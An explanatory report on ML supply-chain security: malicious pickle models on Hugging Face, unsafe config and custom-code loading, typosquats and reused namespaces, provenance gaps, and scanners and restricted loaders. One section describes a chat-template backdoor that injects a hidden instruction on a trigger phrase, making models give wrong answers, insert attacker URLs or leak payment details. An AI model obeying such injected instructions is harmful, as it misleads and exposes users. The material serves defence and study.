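In *From .pth to p0wned*, the security company Rapid7 reports finding a Hugging Face account that had uploaded PyTorch files containing malware. Two of the files, kcp.pth and ws.pth, were only 495 bytes each, far too small to hold a useful model. A third, wsc.pth, was about 1.5 KB.

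If a developer loaded wsc.pth with PyTorch without restricting loading to weights, the pickle instructions started a short script. The script checked the machine's processor type, downloaded a Linux program of about 2.8 MB from the same Hugging Face account, made the program executable and ran it. The two smaller files instead fetched a similar script from the attacker's own server and ran it without saving it to disk.

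The program was a beacon, which contacts the attacker's server and waits for commands. The attacker built it with VShell, a remote-control tool originally made for security teams that simulate attacks. VShell lets its operator run commands and transfer files on the infected machine. The beacon reached its server through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hid the server's real address. A company monitoring its network would have seen connections to Hugging Face and Cloudflare, which many developers use every day.

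Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and Rapid7 names no victims. Few people looking for a language model would choose a 495-byte file, but an attacker could put the same commands in a working full-size model.

### Custom model code

Some models need code that the Transformers library doesn't contain. If researchers invent a new kind of layer, they can put Python files for it in the model's repository beside the weights, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Transformers runs these files only if the developer loading the model sets trust_remote_code to true. Python then executes them like any other program on the machine.

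*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, the share was 4.65%. Nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face models with custom code were for generating text, as the retailer's chatbot does.

Developers often misunderstand the option. Siddiq and colleagues read roughly 600 discussions on forums and GitHub and found that many users thought it only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which fixes the version of the code but doesn't control whether it runs.

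The researchers also searched the custom code for malware. Of the 128,487 files they had collected from five hubs, about half were Python files that could run during loading. They compared these with 7,657 malware signatures. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code matched at least one signature, but most of the matches were for an unusual file format or for references to virtual machines. The researchers found no clear evidence of malware. Signatures match only known patterns, so this result can't rule out new or well-disguised malware.

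### Configuration files that name code

Loading a configuration file can run a stranger's commands even if the developer never turns on custom code. In some libraries, this file can specify which Python class should handle part of the model. Hydra, a helper library, imports whatever the file specifies and calls it with the settings listed beside it. Hydra also accepts ordinary functions, so a few lines of text can do the same harm as a pickle file.

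Unit 42 found this flaw in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. The victim only had to load the attacker's model in the usual way with a vulnerable version of the library. Uni2TS and FlexTok work exclusively with safetensors, a format that stores weights without code. The format gave no protection here because the attacker put text in the configuration or the metadata, and the library treated that text as code.

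The flaw in NeMo had probably existed since 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format in January 2026. All three teams have released fixes that accept only approved names. Unit 42 had found no attacks through these flaws by December 2025. It also found that almost 50 of the libraries behind Hugging Face models use Hydra in some way. Many may use it safely, but a developer could make the same mistake in any of them.

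### Chat templates

The template that formats the chatbot's input is also a program. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the software that runs the model executes the template on every call. Many templates come inside GGUF files, each of which holds a model's weights, tokenizer settings and template, usually for a compressed version of the model. Community members, rather than the model's original developers, make many of these files. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million of them in April 2026.

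A template can attack the server if the software runs it without a sandbox, which is a barrier between a program and the rest of the machine. SGLang, a tool for serving language models, had such a flaw in April 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, the malicious code ran when a request reached the part of SGLang that ranks documents by relevance, not when the model was loaded. A security test that only loaded the model would therefore have missed it.

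A sandbox doesn't prevent a template from changing the text that the model receives. Fogel and colleagues modified templates to insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase. Without the phrase, the template produced exactly the same text as the original. The attack worked only if the victim ran the model with the bundled template and someone entered the phrase. The phrase could be an ordinary expression, so someone might enter it by accident.

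In tests on 18 models, the hidden instruction reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. A different instruction made the models include web addresses chosen by the attacker in more than 80% of cases. The researchers also tested models that controlled agents, and in one demonstration a web-browsing agent gave away a user's full payment details.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the modified files. A developer can compare a template with the one from the original provider, since both are readable text. But companies often customise templates for good reasons, so a difference isn't proof of an attack. Attackers can also train similar behaviour into the weights, which contain no readable text to compare.

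### Flaws in the loading software

A library can also be unsafe because of an ordinary programming mistake. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes one in NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for recommendation systems. The library's function for loading checkpoints (saved states of a model) handled pickle data unsafely, so a malicious checkpoint could run code with full administrator rights on the machine that loaded it.

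CVE-2026-25874, a flaw in Hugging Face's robotics library LeRobot, lets an attacker run code without supplying a model file. With LeRobot, a robot can send its observations to another computer, which runs the model and returns the robot's next actions. The two machines exchange pickle data without encryption or a login. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874*, anyone who can reach the running service over the network can run code on the server or on the robot's side by sending a crafted message.

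The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher told LeRobot's developers about the problem in December 2025. They replied in January that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. The flaw was still open in April, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed versions through 0.5.1 as affected and gave no fixed version. Hugging Face had created safetensors because pickle is dangerous, yet LeRobot's code contained comments that silenced a security tool's warnings about pickle.

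An SBOM is useful against this kind of flaw, because LeRobot is a named package with a public CVE. A malicious model file usually has no CVE, and updating the library helps only if the update makes loading stricter.

### How many models are risky or malicious

Far more models use formats that could run code than contain malicious code. In March 2024 Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and classed 59% as unsafe. They counted the NumPy and ONNX formats as unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues consider both safe from code injection. Without these two formats, the share falls to about 40%. Zhao and colleagues looked at the whole hub in July 2024 and found that over 55% of models used pickle-based formats. This share may be higher because the most downloaded repositories moved to safetensors sooner than the rest.

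These percentages are now out of date. The hub grew from about 761,000 models in July 2024 to about 2.1 million in January 2026, according to Siddiq and colleagues. Its many GGUF files don't use pickle, although their templates carry the risks described above.

Zhao and colleagues also made the first large count of malicious models. They built a tool called MalHug and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug takes pickle files apart without running them, looks for risky instructions, and converts suspicious parts back into readable Python. It also extracts the functions in Keras Lambda layers. It then traces how data moves through the code, because a program that reads a password and sends it to an outside server is much more suspicious than one that only opens a network connection. MalHug also searches for known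 patterns, such as malicious shell commands. The researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

Researchers examined 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones. Of these, 76 used pickle-based formats and 15 used Lambda layers. One malicious model, baller10, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The researchers also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

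The true number of malicious models was probably higher than 91. The researchers had no access to restricted models, their list of dangerous functions was incomplete, and disguised code could have escaped the analysis. MalHug's model checks covered only saved model files, so they would have missed an attack in custom Python code or a chat template. The copy of the hub also lacked any models that attackers or Hugging Face had already deleted. However, some of the flagged code turned out to be researchers' harmless demonstrations, so some of the 91 models may not have been real attacks.

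In 2024, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in an isolated environment, recorded what each one did, and found 14 that were malicious. Nine used the same code to open a backdoor. The other five looked like experiments and did things that caused little harm, such as opening a web browser or listing the files in a folder.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) used a similar approach, running 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face. Its tool flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all of them were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running system commands to opening reverse shells. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four more real malware samples, which the researchers reported to Hugging Face in November.

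| Study | Models checked | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 13 |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 | 14 | 108 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026 | 77,974 | 23 | 29 |

The rates can't show whether malicious uploads are becoming more common, because the studies covered different kinds of models. Zhao and colleagues' total includes 133,058 empty repositories and many models in formats that can't run code, which lowers their rate. The 2026 study covered only PyTorch and Keras files, where code is easier to hide, and left out the roughly 12% of its collected models that needed extra software to run. Like the counts of malicious packages, these rates don't reflect how many people used each model. A developer who uses only well-known models will probably encounter fewer malicious files than the rates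 suggest, provided that the models' creators still own the repositories.

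## Fake, taken-over and silently changed model repositories

Loading software finds a model by its name, so a developer who wants a well-known model can end up running a stranger's files. The developer may have picked a similar name, or the name may have since passed to a new owner. Even the rightful owner can replace the files after the developer has tested them.

### Lookalike repositories

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's own name, as in "google/gemma-7b". Account names are unique, but any account can use any model name, so an attacker can copy the model name exactly and only has to invent a plausible account name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes attackers who register organisations under the names of known companies, or similar names, and upload compromised models that look like the companies' own. Hugging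 Face's website shows a badge beside verified organisations, but a developer who copies a model's name from a tutorial into a program may never see it.

In 2025 researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded to find lookalikes. They classed 1,574 as potentially malicious typosquats, and 10.4% of these, roughly 160, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. They also found 625 lookalike datasets, and 42.2% of those they sampled showed signs of deliberate impersonation. Among 127,011 organisations, 302 had names that fitted a squatting pattern, but only 4.8% of the 302 showed explicit malicious intent.

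The figure of 1,574 is best read as a count of suspected imitations. Many legitimate models have names close to a famous one because they are modified versions of it, such as "mlabonne/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated", which isn't from Meta. The comparison would also miss imitations of anything outside the top 100, including most new releases, which are attractive to imitate because few people know yet which account is the real one.

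### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The genuine repository was "openai/privacy-filter". On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a different repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter".

According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The only real difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script from it. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message. The script took its commands from a public website, so the attacker could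 change them without editing the repository.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Most of these names were a first name, a last name and three digits.

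Downloads are at least as easy to inflate as likes. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for certain files, by default the model's configuration file, including HEAD requests, which ask about a file without transferring it. Hugging Face also doesn't remove repeat downloads by the same user. A total of 244,000 downloads over 18 hours is about four requests a second, which a single computer could send. The totals may not be final either. In a July 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported all-time counts that fell from one day to the next, possibly because of corrections.

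The 244,000 figure therefore doesn't show how many victims there were, and HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the script. The inflated count probably still helped the attacker, since topping the trending list brings real visitors.

HiddenLayer traced some of the suspicious accounts to another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on April 24. The repositories had names borrowed from popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A server used in the attack had also distributed malware connected to a typosquat on npm, so the same people may be attacking both package registries and model hubs.

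### Deleted accounts and reused names

An attacker doesn't need a lookalike if the original name becomes free. Two researchers at Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, describe how that can happen on Hugging Face:

1. A developer writes a model's full name, account included, into a program.
2. The model's owner deletes the account. Hugging Face makes the account name available again, and the program's requests for the model fail.
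3. An attacker registers the account name, creates a repository with the old model name and uploads different files.
4. The program's requests succeed again, and it loads the attacker's files.

The failed requests in the second step at least alert the developer, but no requests fail if the owner first transfers the model to another account, for example because another company has bought the business. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and users have no reason to update their code. The redirect continues after the owner deletes the old account. But if an attacker registers the old account name and recreates the model under it, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and programs that still use the old name load the attacker's files without any request failing.

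The problem also affects companies that never visit Hugging Face, because cloud providers offer its models in their own catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano found models with deleted owners in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Vertex AI still marked such models as verified for deployment. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. They then deployed the model from the catalogue and gained access to the machine running it.

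On Vertex AI, they reached a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, they got the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's environment. They removed the harmful code after each test. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, also offered several models with reusable names, as did thousands of open-source projects on GitHub.

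Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano describe no fix by Microsoft, Kaggle or Hugging Face, and they wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. Their examples are demonstrations and don't show whether criminals have used the method.

GitHub has the same problem with renamed organisations, whose old names become available to anyone. It partly addresses this by permanently retiring the combination of owner and repository name in some cases, including when people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the rename. A similar rule on a model hub would protect heavily used models, but not the thousands with few users.

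In June 2026 Unit 42 described a flaw in Google's Python tools for Vertex AI that let attackers hijack companies' own models during upload. The tools stored uploads in a cloud folder with a predictable default name and didn't check who owned the folder. An attacker with a separate Google Cloud account could divert an upload, tamper with the model and run code on the servers that used it. Google has fixed the flaw.

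### Names, branches and revisions

The files behind a model's name can change even if the owner stays the same. Suppose the retailer's servers download the base model from the hub when they start. The retailer's developer tests the chatbot on Monday, and on Wednesday the model's owner uploads new weights to the main branch. A server that started on Tuesday runs the weights the developer tested, but one added on Thursday to handle extra customers runs the new weights, even though both servers have the same code and signed container image.

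The new weights may be a genuine improvement that happens to give worse answers about returns, or they may come from someone who stole the owner's access token. An attacker inside the hub could alter many repositories at once. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models.

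If the developer pins the commit hash of Monday's revision, both servers load Monday's files. In practice nobody can create different files with the same commit hash, so a new owner of the account can't substitute them either:

| How the chatbot refers to its base model | The owner uploads new weights | An attacker takes over a deleted account's name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Loads the new weights | Loads the attacker's files |
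| Name and branch | Loads whatever the branch now contains | Loads the attacker's files if that branch exists |
| Name and commit hash | Loads the tested files | Download fails, unless the repository contains the original revision |
| Retailer's own stored copy | Loads the tested files | Loads the tested files |

Whoever controls a repository can usually move a version label such as "v1.0", even though it looks permanent. The attackers moved the Trivy add-on's labels in March 2026. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit and, for sensitive systems, keeping a scanned copy in the company's own storage. They also advise searching code for model names in places developers overlook, such as default settings and comments.

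Pinning does not protect the developer if the pinned revision is already harmful. It also covers only one repository, so the developer has to pin the chatbot's adapter and base model separately. A pinned revision would not have helped with the fake Privacy Filter either, because its script fetched its commands from elsewhere.

When a provider runs a model on its own servers, the customer has no files to hash. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats the lack of a fixed model version as a software defect. It contrasts "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI could point to newer versions, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which refers to a fixed version. The weights, built-in instructions and safety filters behind the general name can all change without notice. The dated name is better, but the customer still has to trust the provider not to change the model behind it.

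Developers seem to check very little of this. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them by name in the code of more than 5,000 GitHub repositories. It then analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns it found included code that verified where a model came from. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, since developers who do check would be less likely to use a flagged model.

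### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies

A commit hash identifies a repository's files, but not the model they were derived from. Many models on the hub are altered versions of others. Suppose the retailer switches to a smaller model already adapted to customer service. One user fine-tuned a company's original model, a second merged the result with another model, a third compressed the merged model, and a fourth uploaded a copy.

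Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. It changes the weights, so the new files have new hashes, and comparing hashes can't show whether two different files are related. The main link between a fine-tuned model and its parent is a field called base_model in the repository's metadata. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the hub's models.

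Model cards, the pages that describe models, often don't identify a model's parent, the model it was directly derived from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or had one with no useful information about the model's origin. The remaining cards often named only the original ancestor. From a manual check of 500 cards, the paper estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

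Sometimes a trace of a model's origin survives by accident. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, which still contains the name "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". An uploader can edit that line like any other text.

If the first user had published an adapter instead of a full set of weights, the retailer would have to combine it with the right base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters for particular base models and checked a random 40 for each model family. Of those that loaded, 66% were for a different base model from the one searched for. Many were valid adapters for another version of the same model, so the mismatch shows how unreliable a search by name is, rather than how many adapters are faulty.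 *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a separate problem, that 56.67% of models derived through adapters omitted their licence.

The second user merges the fine-tuned model with another. In a simple merge, each new weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parents, for example 0.6 times the weight in model A plus 0.4 times the weight in model B. The merged model has two lines of ancestors, and a problem could come from either. Its files contain neither parent intact, and others know the proportions only if the second user publishes them.

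The third user quantises the merged model, storing its weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16. The model then needs less memory, but almost every stored value changes. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of language models' internal signals, shows how this breaks the connection even for careful users. It recorded the exact revisions of its full-precision models and the hashes of a 4-bit version, but couldn't verify that the 4-bit files came from the same revision as the full-precision model. It therefore couldn't tell whether differences between the two were due to quantisation.

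The last user uploads an exact copy of the quantised file. This step is the easiest to trace because the copy has the same file hash as its source. But the copy is in a new repository with a different owner and history, so a commit hash from the old repository cannot be used to find it. The uploader can also describe the model as original work. In June 2024, for example, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

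By this point the retailer may be unable to tell whether a warning about the original model applies to its own. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 fine-tuned descendants of the flagged models, but they relied on the base_model field, so their figure omits descendants with no parent listed there. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which lacked a licence or a stated method of derivation. Using machine learning to predict the missing methods raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The predictions are useful for finding models to investigate, but they aren't records of how those models were derived.

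The weights are better evidence of ancestry, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, converts any quantised weights back to ordinary numbers, then measures how similar two models' weights are at the same positions. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merge by finding the weighted average of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged weights. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

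On 15 real models with documented origins, modelDNA identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among its eight candidates, and made no false matches. The test was small, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool withstands deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. It also can't detect distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. Sometimes it can't distinguish between closely related parents, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. A match shows only that two models are related, so a fine-tuned model with a hidden backdoor could match its parent just as closely as one without.

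## Scanning model files and loading them safely

A developer who can't establish where a model came from can still check its files for harmful code. A static scanner examines a file without running it, while a dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records what it does. Developers can also stop harmful code from running by using a restricted loader, which blocks any function that isn't on an approved list, or a format such as safetensors, which stores only data.

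### Static scanners

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository whenever someone commits a change, and warns visitors about unsafe ones. It also displays the functions and classes that each pickle file imports, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. The hub runs its own pickle scanner, Picklescan, alongside the antivirus program ClamAV and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on the hub too. A file without a scan badge may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file is clean.

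Picklescan and Protect AI's open-source ModelScan compare a file's imports with a denylist of known dangerous functions. Such a list can't be complete, because Python and its popular libraries contain many functions that can run a command indirectly, and it also produces false alarms. In March 2025, JFrog (2025) examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false positives. Many came from getattr, which is common in harmless models. JFrog sells a competing scanner, which decompiles the suspicious code and checks how it uses each function.

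Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, accepts only imports on an allowlist. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's top repositories. It left out any function that could run code, change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialisation. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

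*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports far worse results: Fickling flagged 2,834 of 3,000 well-liked Hugging Face models that the researchers treated as harmless. Many of these models used ordinary imports that PyTorch's own restricted loader accepts but that were missing from Fickling's list.

Static scanners also miss attacks. JFrog describes a model that the hub marked as safe even though loading it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. Scanners can miss new techniques too. CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in Keras, let a model in the supposedly safe .keras format run code even with Keras's safe mode on. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that its scanner recognised such files before the flaw became public, because a member of its bug bounty programme had reported the flaw. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that some of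 the hub's other scanners still missed them weeks after the disclosure.

### The nullifAI models

A scanner can miss even a well-known attack if it reads the file differently from the software that loads it. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell but had no "unsafe" label, and named the technique nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a screenshot of the hub's scan results showed that Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem, while Picklescan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle.

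The malicious instructions were at the start of the pickle data, and the data was damaged soon after them. Picklescan checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the damage produced an error instead of a warning. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first, so the reverse shell had already started when the loader reached the damage and stopped.

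ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan warned about the intact file but reported only an error for a slightly damaged copy, even though loading that copy still wrote the text.

The two models probably threatened few people. Their files used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. A company that scans its own downloads can avoid the same mistake by rejecting any file whose scan fails.

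### False alarms across a whole hub

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if nearly all the files it checks are harmless. Take Zhao and colleagues' count of 91 malicious models among about 705,000, and suppose a scanner detects 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 91 | 82 | 9 |
| Harmless | 704,909 | 7,049 | 697,860 |
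| Total | 705,000 | 7,131 | 697,869 |

Only about one in 87 flagged models is malicious. If there were ten times as many malicious models, about nine in ten flags would still be false. For half of the flags to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 8,600 harmless models.

The 90% and 1% are assumptions, but a real test gave a similar result. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that four static scanners together flagged 565 of 10,000 models. The researchers checked the flagged models by hand and confirmed that eight, or about one in 71, were malicious.

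If a hub deleted every model that the scanner in the example flagged, it would remove 86 harmless models for each malicious one. At ten minutes per model, one person would need about 30 working weeks to review all the flagged models by hand. A hub can instead display a warning and leave the decision to users, as Hugging Face does, but users who see too many false warnings learn to ignore them. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

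Some of these warnings are deliberate. Protect AI flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code seems to be for, because attackers can disguise harmful code. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. This policy can suit the retailer, which needs only one language model and can choose another if a scanner flags its first choice. A hub that wants to remove malware without driving away honest users needs a more precise second test for the flagged models.

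### Dynamic scanners

Dynamic scanners can provide that second test. One of them, ModelShield, which *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* introduces, works as follows:

1. It identifies the file's format and loads the model in a separate process with limits on memory and processor time.
2. It gives the model an artificial input of the right kind, such as a random image, because some malicious code runs only when the model makes a prediction.
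3. It records the system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. It links each one to the loading or prediction step that caused it.
4. It compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

One pattern matches if the model opens a file of SSH keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. Opening the file alone doesn't trigger a match, because machine learning software sometimes reads sensitive files for ordinary reasons. Disguising the function that reads the keys doesn't prevent a match, because the operating system still receives the same requests. In the researchers' test, ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion methods, and none of the static scanners detected them all.

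The researchers scanned 145,000 models that users uploaded to three hubs between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and confirmed that 41 were malicious, all on Hugging Face. Of these, ModelScan detected 29%, Picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and a fourth static scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only models that ModelShield found. In the 10,000-model test, ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

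The paper classes only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, but its weights file was 10.2 kB instead of the expected size of about 300 MB. It opened a reverse shell, and it had been on the hub for three days and downloaded 108 times by the time ModelShield flagged it.

One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,856 models a day. At that speed, it would need about 145 days to check 705,000 models, but only a day and a half to check the 7,131 that the static scanner in the example flagged. A hub could run static scanners on everything and ModelShield on the flagged models. That would remove many false alarms, but it wouldn't find the nine malicious models that the static scanner missed. Hubs can also run many copies at once, and the researchers consider ModelShield fast enough to screen every upload.

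*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes a tool that monitors what a model does to the computer during loading, prediction and training, and reports anything outside what the tool's developers defined as normal. It therefore doesn't need a list of harmful patterns. In the developers' tests, it caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that used a flaw not yet public. The approach relies on models behaving much more predictably than ordinary programs, so an unusual but harmless model could cause a false alarm.

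Both tools can observe only what happens during the test. They can miss malicious code that waits for a certain date or input, needs a package the test machine doesn't have, or runs only on Windows, if the scanner uses Linux.

### Restricted loaders and PickleBall

A restricted loader protects the user when a model is loaded, even if every scanner has missed the attack. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, but its list of approved functions is short, and many legitimate models need functions outside it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories whose models were available only as pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the loader blocks. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

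Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, turn off PyTorch's restriction so that their models keep working. A developer who loads a flair model in the usual way may not know that the restriction is off.

The researchers built PickleBall to write a longer list for each library. Whoever saved a flair model used classes defined in flair's source code, so that code shows what a genuine model should contain. PickleBall works out the list before it opens any model:

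1. It starts a queue with the class of model that the user expects to load.
2. It takes the next class from the queue and checks whether the class has its own method for rebuilding saved objects. If so, PickleBall approves the function that this method uses and adds the types of the function's inputs to the queue.
3. If the class has no such method, PickleBall approves the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
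4. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty.

PickleBall produces two lists, one of items that the pickle file may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For the flair library, it approved 1,186 imports and 62 calls. Creating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the developer must repeat this only when the library changes.

PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and continues. It stops with an error only if the model tries to use the placeholder. This lets it load the many legitimate models that contain leftover details of their training that aren't needed for predictions.

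Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all the malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones, or 62.3%. Both loaded every harmless model from 11 of the 16 libraries. PickleBall's advantage came from the other five, especially flair, where it loaded 17 of 18 models and PyTorch's loader loaded none. Forty-four of PickleBall's 51 failures involved two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, where many saved models referred to the library's code by inconsistent names.

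PickleBall isn't yet fully automatic. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work. An attacker might also be able to combine approved functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* used the same 336 models to test ModelShield and several other scanners, which allows a direct comparison:

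| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Static scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 | 91 |
| Casey and colleagues' tool | Dynamic scanner | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic scanner | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's default loader | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
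| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |

The dynamic scanners look worse here than they would against real attackers. Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of those only printed text. People probably uploaded many of them to show that an attack was possible. Restricted loaders block such models too, because they check which functions a file uses and not what the functions do. When a loader blocks a harmless model, the retailer has to choose another model or add an exception. The greater danger is that a frustrated developer turns the restriction off.

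Restricted loaders can also have flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes one in PyTorch's loader before version 2.10.0, where a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code despite the restriction. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a scanner trained by machine learning, argues that scanning is safer because a restricted loader has to open the dangerous file. A company can scan the file first and then open it with a restricted loader.

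Pradhan and colleagues showed that attackers can still get past many of these tools. The strongest of their three new attacks had a 63% evasion rate across scanners. They recommend that loaders check whether anyone has altered the Python installation before trusting an approved library. With this check, PyTorch's loader blocked all 3,000 of their malicious test files, up from 2,039, without wrongly blocking any additional harmless models. They also advise hubs to scan models' lists of required packages and to search PyPI for packages that attackers could use to run code.

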